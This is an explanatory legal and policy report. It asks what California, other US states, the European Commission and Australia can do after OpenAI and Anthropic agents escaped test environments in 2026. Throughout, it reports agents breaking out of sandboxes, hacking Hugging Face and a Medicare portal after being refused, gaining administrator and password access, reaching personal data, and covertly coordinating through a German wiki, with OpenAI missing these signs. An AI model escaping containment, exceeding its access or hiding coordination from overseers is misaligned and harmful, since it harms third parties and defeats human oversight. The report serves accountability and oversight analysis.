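On 10 August a committee of the state legislature held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law, SB 53, was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

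Snow's statement was an official's opinion, not a ruling. If the attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to report, a judge would decide whether the company had a duty to do so, though OpenAI would quote Snow in its defence.

The emergency office has little power over developers. It must review the reports developers send and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies. SB 53 does not let it demand more documents, inspect a laboratory, stop a test or impose a fine. It also cannot easily warn the public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

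Cal OES has two other sources of information. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The office may review these reports but does not have to. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI should probably have sent at least one before July, but those summaries are confidential too.

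An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered the attack, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the type of event, because the bill's definition included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, and it did not require deception. But the event also had to increase the risk of a disaster, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened.

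### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, unless Congress overrides them first. Both define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. If an identical attack happened in January 2027, the developer could therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. California's maximum penalty is $1 million for any violation. New York has the same limit for a first violation but can seek up to $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline will help officials if a model injures someone, but not if an incident falls below the reporting threshold.

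Illinois has made the more useful change by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 53 only requires developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors. If a company has promised to monitor its tests continuously and is not doing so, an auditor could find out before an agent escapes.

### The attorney general's suit

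The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has much stronger powers than the emergency office and can use them without its permission or a report from a developer. He can subpoena documents before he files a lawsuit, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Employees can also go to him directly, even before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

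Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, and the pause ended on 1 October. The pause appears to have been voluntary, in which case OpenAI did not need permission to resume.

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, its business arm, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it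 had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the state's other examples: the software library RubyGems, a German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

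These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them in court. The figure of 80 is probably the best supported, because it came from OpenAI. But it counts losses of control during testing, and the state has not shown that each one affected an outside organisation.

#### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its users and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. Headwaters Wire reports that he relies partly on OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

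This approach avoids the hardest question in federal hacking law, which is whether a company can intend a break-in that it did not direct. If OpenAI promised monitoring and did not carry it out, the promise was misleading regardless of what the agents intended. The state also does not have to show that any customer lost money.

An injunction may be easier to get under California's law than under the federal consumer law. California's law also covers a business that has broken it in the past, unlike the section that the Federal Trade Commission relies on. Judges still want evidence that the conduct is likely to happen again. More than 80 losses of control are good evidence of that, so the count matters for an injunction as well as for the size of the fine.

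#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or interferes with a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river. A judge can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger (called abatement). California courts have stretched the idea before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes. The companies later settled for $305 million.

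Unlike lead paint, which stays on the walls until somebody removes it, the Hugging Face attack ended in July. Bonta therefore has to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing tests are the dangerous condition. He argues that businesses and governments should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards, and the judge would have to decide whether they are good enough.

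#### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, even though a large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, whether or not any incident is reportable. Only the attorney general can sue over this, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

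The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53, whose penalty section provides for monetary penalties and does not mention injunctions. To sue under SB 53, Bonta would also have to show that the models involved were trained with enough computing power to count as frontier models. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any business. It also lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so a suit under it could still involve a dispute about SB 53.

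As attorney general, Bonta also supervises charities, a role that the suit's two claims do not use, and his office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the state told OpenAI it has an "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. Bonta is also building his office's expertise in AI, which it will need if the case depends on how to contain an agent.

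#### The dispute over documents

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) centres on Bonta's accusation that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. Bonta says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

OpenAI describes its conduct differently. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the internal records that would show who knew what in May.

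Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. He could instead have just asked a judge to enforce it. The lawsuit lets him demand documents through discovery and question OpenAI's staff under oath, but it also lets OpenAI challenge his whole case first.

#### OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out

OpenAI also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big AI laboratories have found. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed agents that entered outside systems without permission. But this is a weak legal defence, because a business usually cannot escape liability by showing that its rivals behave the same way. The complaint may even help the state, because if every major laboratory knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will find it harder to deny that the attack was foreseeable.

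The fairness argument is better. OpenAI published its role in the attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and it gave the state the figure of 80. A company that investigated less thoroughly would have a smaller number to report. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information would face more scrutiny than those that do not. A lawsuit that relies on a company's own count may discourage other companies from making one.

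#### What a judge could order

If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, for example by adding continuous human monitoring or using a sandbox that an outsider has checked. No other California official can do this. The order would have to be precise enough to enforce, which is difficult because test methods change every few months.

Bonta could ask for a temporary order before the trial. In California, public officials can get such orders somewhat more easily than private plaintiffs can. If an official will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave harm. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court on 28 September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to *OpenAI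 hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

### What the penalty could come to

The Unfair Competition Law sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta is seeking it from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation, which no court has decided for an attack by AI agents.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
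|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

The highest figure in the table, $44 million, is more than 200 times the lowest, $200,000, although the conduct is the same. Neither would be a heavy burden for OpenAI. At its reported 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion, it would take in $200,000 in about half an hour and $44 million in just over four days, and its revenue has grown a great deal since.

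A judge might count misleading statements as the violations instead of the agents' behaviour, because Bonta's main theory is that OpenAI misled people. Johnson & Johnson lost a case of this kind over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted the misleading communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million. If a judge counted each person who read OpenAI's assurances as a violation, a million readers would bring the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

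That total is as unrealistic as the trillions in the Australian privacy case against Optus. California judges must also weigh how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford. Any penalty would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued over the attack before Bonta did. It filed against the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 29 September. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

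LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing or were wilfully blind to it, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

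The suit relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under it, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious defense, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Another difficulty is that the section concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

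The main weakness in LASST's case is whether it has the right to sue. The computer-crime law lets the owner of the computer or data sue, but Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to. LASST is instead relying on the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the break-in was an unlawful business practice. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice, but the attorney general is exempt from this requirement.

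LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The court required that the organisation be responding to a threat to its mission, and that the spending be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. A group that mostly brings lawsuits may find that separation harder to show.

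LASST cannot collect the $2,500 penalties even if it wins, because only public prosecutors can. But its suit doesn't depend on Bonta's, so it could continue if he settled with OpenAI. The judge would have less reason to issue a second order, though, if the settlement already required the company to change its testing.

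## Can the European Commission act on an incident inside a lab?

The European Commission can act on an incident inside an AI lab only if the EU AI Act covers the model involved, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model the developer is still testing. California's attorney general avoided that problem by suing OpenAI under a law that applies to any business. The Commission has powers over frontier AI that Congress has not given any American regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, fine the developer and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the European market. By 6 December it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, but had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

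### How the Act divides the work

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose model is software trained for many different tasks, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The strictest of these rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

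National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a recruitment program built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If a Spanish software company built the same program on the same model, Spain's authority would supervise that company. Spain's authority would also supervise a Spanish employer that used either program.

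National authorities remain responsible for some systems regardless of who builds them, including medical devices and other products that EU safety law already covers, and AI for critical infrastructure or the courts. They would therefore handle the faulty triage model from the earlier example if it were a medical device. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

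The AI Office will also receive the serious incident reports that Article 73 requires for the high-risk systems it supervises. Nobody has to send these reports before December 2027. The Omnibus did not change Article 73's start date, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 applies to no systems until then.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can see documents but cannot punish anyone under the Act. Under Article 77, as the Omnibus amended it, an equality commission investigating a recruitment program asks the market surveillance authority for the file, and the authority must get the documents from the company if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, so a data protection authority that found a GDPR breach in the file could fine the company, while many equality bodies could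 only publish their concerns or support a lawsuit.

### Powers over a model

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

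If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. METR's staff have similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

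The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research now work inside the companies under agreements, so the Commission may have difficulty appointing the evaluators who know these labs best.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said that the office could restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market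 and that its strongest power is to impose fines, but his first claim conflicts with both Article 93 and Sioli's statement.

However, Scannell is closer to the truth than the text suggests, because Article 93 provides for requests, and the Commission's remedy if a company refuses one is a fine. He also argues that a restriction might achieve little if the model stays available on the internet. That is a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, but less so for OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their best models on servers they control and can block users, as Anthropic did in June after the US government's order.

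The Commission can act faster through interim measures. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can issue a binding decision in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. One example the regulation gives of an interim measure is keeping a model off the market.

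An interim measure might stop a company from testing its next model, which withdrawing a product would not do. Keeping a model off the market is only one example of what the Commission can order, so it could perhaps tell a developer to stop running hacking tests until the test environment is secure. The Commission has not tried this, and it would still have to show an apparent infringement, which depends on whether the Act covers the test.

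The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, including OpenAI, and equals about 11 days' revenue. Italy's €15 million fine was roughly a day and a half of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

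The Commission has more enforcement powers over a company's AI systems than over its models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can enter the EU business premises of a company whose systems it supervises. It can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income for each day the company ignores an order. The articles on models allow fines but not these inspections or daily payments.

### The duty to report a serious incident

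Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. If the Act covers a model under test, its developer must already report serious incidents.

The trigger is a serious incident, defined as in Article 73. Broadly, this means serious harm or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the Act, unlike California's law, it does not matter whether the model deceived anybody, and there is no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. But a near miss does not count, however alarming.

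The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case of a serious incident. Nobody has reported an injury, and the financial damage seems limited. The strongest argument for calling it serious may rest on fundamental rights. California alleges that OpenAI's agents sometimes reached people's names, birth dates and addresses during their break-ins. If any of those people were in the EU, a regulator that read the definition literally could call this a breach of data protection law, and therefore a serious incident. It might not count under the narrower reading of such breaches in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems.

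Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, does. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. If the Hugging Face attack was a serious cybersecurity breach as the Code defines it, OpenAI's first report was due by 26 July at the latest, five days after it announced that the agents were its own.

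The Code is not law. Providers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Omnibus adds that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. A missed five-day deadline would therefore be evidence of undue delay but would not automatically be a breach.

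### The Anthropic break-ins

Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations, but their case differs from OpenAI's in a way that affects the legal argument. OpenAI's models had to break out of a closed environment to reach Hugging Face, whereas the configuration error had connected the Claude models' test to the real internet from the beginning.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over part of DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. They made more than 15,000 edits between May and June 2026 and appear to have used the wiki to coordinate with one another, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

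Outside researchers made the episode public at the start of September. OpenAI first said it was investigating (Bonifacic 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*). By 7 September it had acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*).

Press accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the edits. Stanciuc writes that they went undetected until late August. Nolan reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about them for weeks, which suggests it knew earlier. This matters because the Code's reporting deadlines run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement.

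OpenAI may have had no duty to tell anyone, regardless of when it found out. Filling a small wiki with messages is a nuisance to the people who run it, but it is hard to call serious harm to property, and nobody has reported that the agents damaged infrastructure or hurt anyone. Many wikis let visitors edit pages, so the agents may not have needed to break in.

German officials had few ways to act. Germany's market surveillance authority could ask the AI Office to examine the matter, but only if it had good reason to suspect a breach of the Act. If it had asked on 7 September, the AI Office could have taken until 7 January 2027 to say whether it would act. German prosecutors can charge people who unlawfully alter data, but they would have to prove intent, and companies cannot be convicted under German criminal law. An AI company's agents used a German website as a message board for about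 two months, and the people with the most power to investigate learned of it after the researchers did, or at about the same time.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on AI models and systems before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running tests, so on a simple reading the Commission has no authority over what happened. Several legal experts have taken this view of the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases.

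Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion helps companies less, because frontier labs train models to sell them, so research is rarely the sole purpose. A company would have a stronger claim to the exclusion if it had built a model purely to study how agents escape and never meant to release it.

#### Real-world testing

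The exclusion for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines that as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. The drafters were evidently thinking of planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients, whereas OpenAI planned a test in a sealed environment and its agents got out.

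The companies can therefore say that an accident is not a real-world test. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is stronger if it does not depend on the exception for real-world testing. Breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test OpenAI designed, so a court could find that the break-in was not "testing" and that the exclusion never covered it. But the court might still find that the exclusion covered the decisions that made the break-in possible, such as turning off the models' filters, which are the decisions a regulator would want to punish.

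The exception fits Anthropic's case somewhat better because that test ran on the live internet, but Anthropic was not testing Claude for its intended purpose in the way the definition describes.

#### Internal use as placing on the market

The exclusion for testing ends when a company places a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Under this reading, a developer could place a model on the market without selling it to anyone.

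Apollo Research finds several ways in which the Act could apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and treats the two research exclusions as the main objections.

The definition of "putting into service" supports including internal use, because it covers a system that a provider supplies for its own use in the EU. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased agent to write the company's software, that would fit the definition quite well. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, also supports including internal use. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers plainly can affect their rights. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should also always be subject to the relevant duties.

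The argument against is that "placing on the market" normally means supplying something to somebody else. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, not models, and a hacking test in San Francisco is not obviously own use in the EU. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. And if running a model internally always placed it on the market, the exclusion for testing would cover almost nothing, because nobody can test a model without running it.

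A sensible middle position would use the ordinary sense of "in service", which covers a model that does a company's everyday work but not one that the company is only examining. That would bring many unreleased agents under the Act, though probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

#### The models already on sale

The Commission may be able to act on an incident inside a lab even if internal use alone does not bring a model under the AI Act. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from its development, as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before they finish training it. Both rules suggest that legislators expected some duties to apply before release. The Commission's guidelines for providers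 also treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's strongest case for acting. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so if the tested model was one of these, or a version of one, the Commission could say that the company had failed in duties it already owed.

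The argument has a gap, because Article 55 applies to each model separately and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A more capable model that the company never releases could therefore fall outside the duties. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased at the time. If OpenAI later sells it in Europe, the Commission can argue that the duties cover the model's whole history. If OpenAI keeps it in the lab, that argument is much weaker, although the public is just as exposed to a model that can escape.

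#### The dates

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The edits to the German wiki came in May and June, and the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic disclosures came in July. Under EU law a penalty generally cannot be heavier than the one in force when the breach happened, and no penalty was in force in July.

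The Commission can still ask about events before August, and it can fine a company that gives misleading answers now. It could also fine a company for failures that continued after 2 August, such as a test environment that was still insecure in September. A fine for the July break-ins alone would probably face the objection that they happened before the power to fine took effect, just as Australia's new penalties came too late for Optus.

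#### Should the law change?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say clearly how it interprets the exclusion for testing. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models, but that the EU would need to update it if the exclusion turns out to be very broad. In his view, the risk appears once the technology exists, before any release. Scannell says the Act is already inadequate for frontier models.

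Lagodinsky's request is reasonable, and developers would benefit too, since OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily tell which of their tests the Act covers. But the Commission has a reason to wait, because a public interpretation would bind it politically without binding the courts, and the first company it fined could use the wording against it. Uncertainty may even make companies more careful for a while, but it also makes an order to stop a dangerous test harder to defend, because the company's lawyers would first argue that the Commission had no jurisdiction.

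### The Commission's inquiries

When enforcement began, the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed "loss of control" among the systemic risks that providers must address. This suggests that the Commission expects to use its new powers on escaped agents.

The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, MLex reported on 7 September. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

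The Commission then turned to the break-ins. Its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests included a question about whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A month later, California's attorney general made a similar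 complaint about OpenAI's answers. The Commission is better placed than he was because it can fine a company for an incomplete reply without first suing it.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could begin them that month or in January. The proceedings had not begun by 6 December. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

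Opening proceedings would change less than the news coverage implies. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and request changes without opening proceedings, and it can order interim measures only before it opens them. It does need proceedings to impose a fine, and it would first have to send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the evidence and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission could drop the case if it found no grounds for a fine, and reopen it later if the company had misled the Commission or the model's risks had changed significantly.

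The AI Office will have to do this work with a small staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office also has to supervise every other provider of general-purpose models and the systems that the Omnibus gave it. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

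## What can a country do when the AI company is abroad?

A country can secure its own computers and restrict what a foreign company sells within its borders, but it usually needs another country's help to punish a company that keeps its staff and money elsewhere. The European Commission has more influence than most governments because AI companies want to keep access to the EU's market of about 450 million people. Australia, with about 28 million people, had no dedicated AI law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026.

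International law generally lets a country apply its laws to acts abroad that have effects at home, but its officials cannot enforce those laws inside another country without that country's permission. Australian police, for example, could not search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. They would have to ask the US Justice Department, under a legal assistance treaty, to obtain the evidence through an American court, and the department could refuse if helping would harm important American interests.

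### The Medicare portal breach

Before dawn on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in California), OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased agent that lacked the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides the portal mainly for researchers who need totals, such as how many people claimed for a particular treatment.

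After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

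| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the signals agency | 88 |
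| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They began testing the claim only after the weekend. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach first.

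OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days, and 29 of those came after its security team had recorded the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. The government took the other 14 days. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident.

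### The agencies that handled the breach

Services Australia had the powers of any owner of a hacked website. It could repair the flaw, take the portal offline and go to the police. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. Services Australia could ask OpenAI for its logs but had no power to demand them. In its email, OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

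The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation. It can examine a government computer and trace what an intruder did. Australian law also lets it disrupt cybercriminals overseas by electronic means, which helps against gangs that courts can't reach. It would make no sense to use that power against a company whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken a call from the prime minister.

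Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator brings agencies together during a serious attack but cannot fine a foreign company or give it orders. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, officials can make only limited use of information that the victim of an attack volunteers to the coordinator, and generally cannot use it to penalise the victim for breaking civil laws. OpenAI was not the victim, so this protection probably would not have covered it if it had gone to the coordinator in August. Australian law also did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. Its critical infrastructure rules put the duty to report an attack on the operator of the affected system, much as the planned American rule does.

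Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, had technical expertise but no power to make a developer hand over a model or stop a test. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants the institute to assess models for a planned regulator.

### Was any personal information involved?

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, can seek large penalties, and the Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country. OpenAI sells ChatGPT there, so being based in California would probably not have protected it. But the Act covers only personal information, and the portal provides totals.

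When Albanese announced the breach, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's email had said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Much of the early assurance therefore depended on a statement from the company that had caused the breach, although the government also ran its own investigation. In November Albanese still described the effect on personal privacy as minor.

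Health statistics can identify people, for example if a table shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town. In 2016 Australia's health department published supposedly anonymous records for about 2.5 million people, and researchers at the University of Melbourne identified some of them. Those records had separate entries for each patient, which makes identification much easier than with totals. Nobody has reported that the agent's files identified anyone.

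If the agent had reached patient records, the OAIC could have investigated both OpenAI for collecting them and Services Australia for failing to protect them. Services Australia would probably also have had to notify the patients.

### Could the police charge OpenAI?

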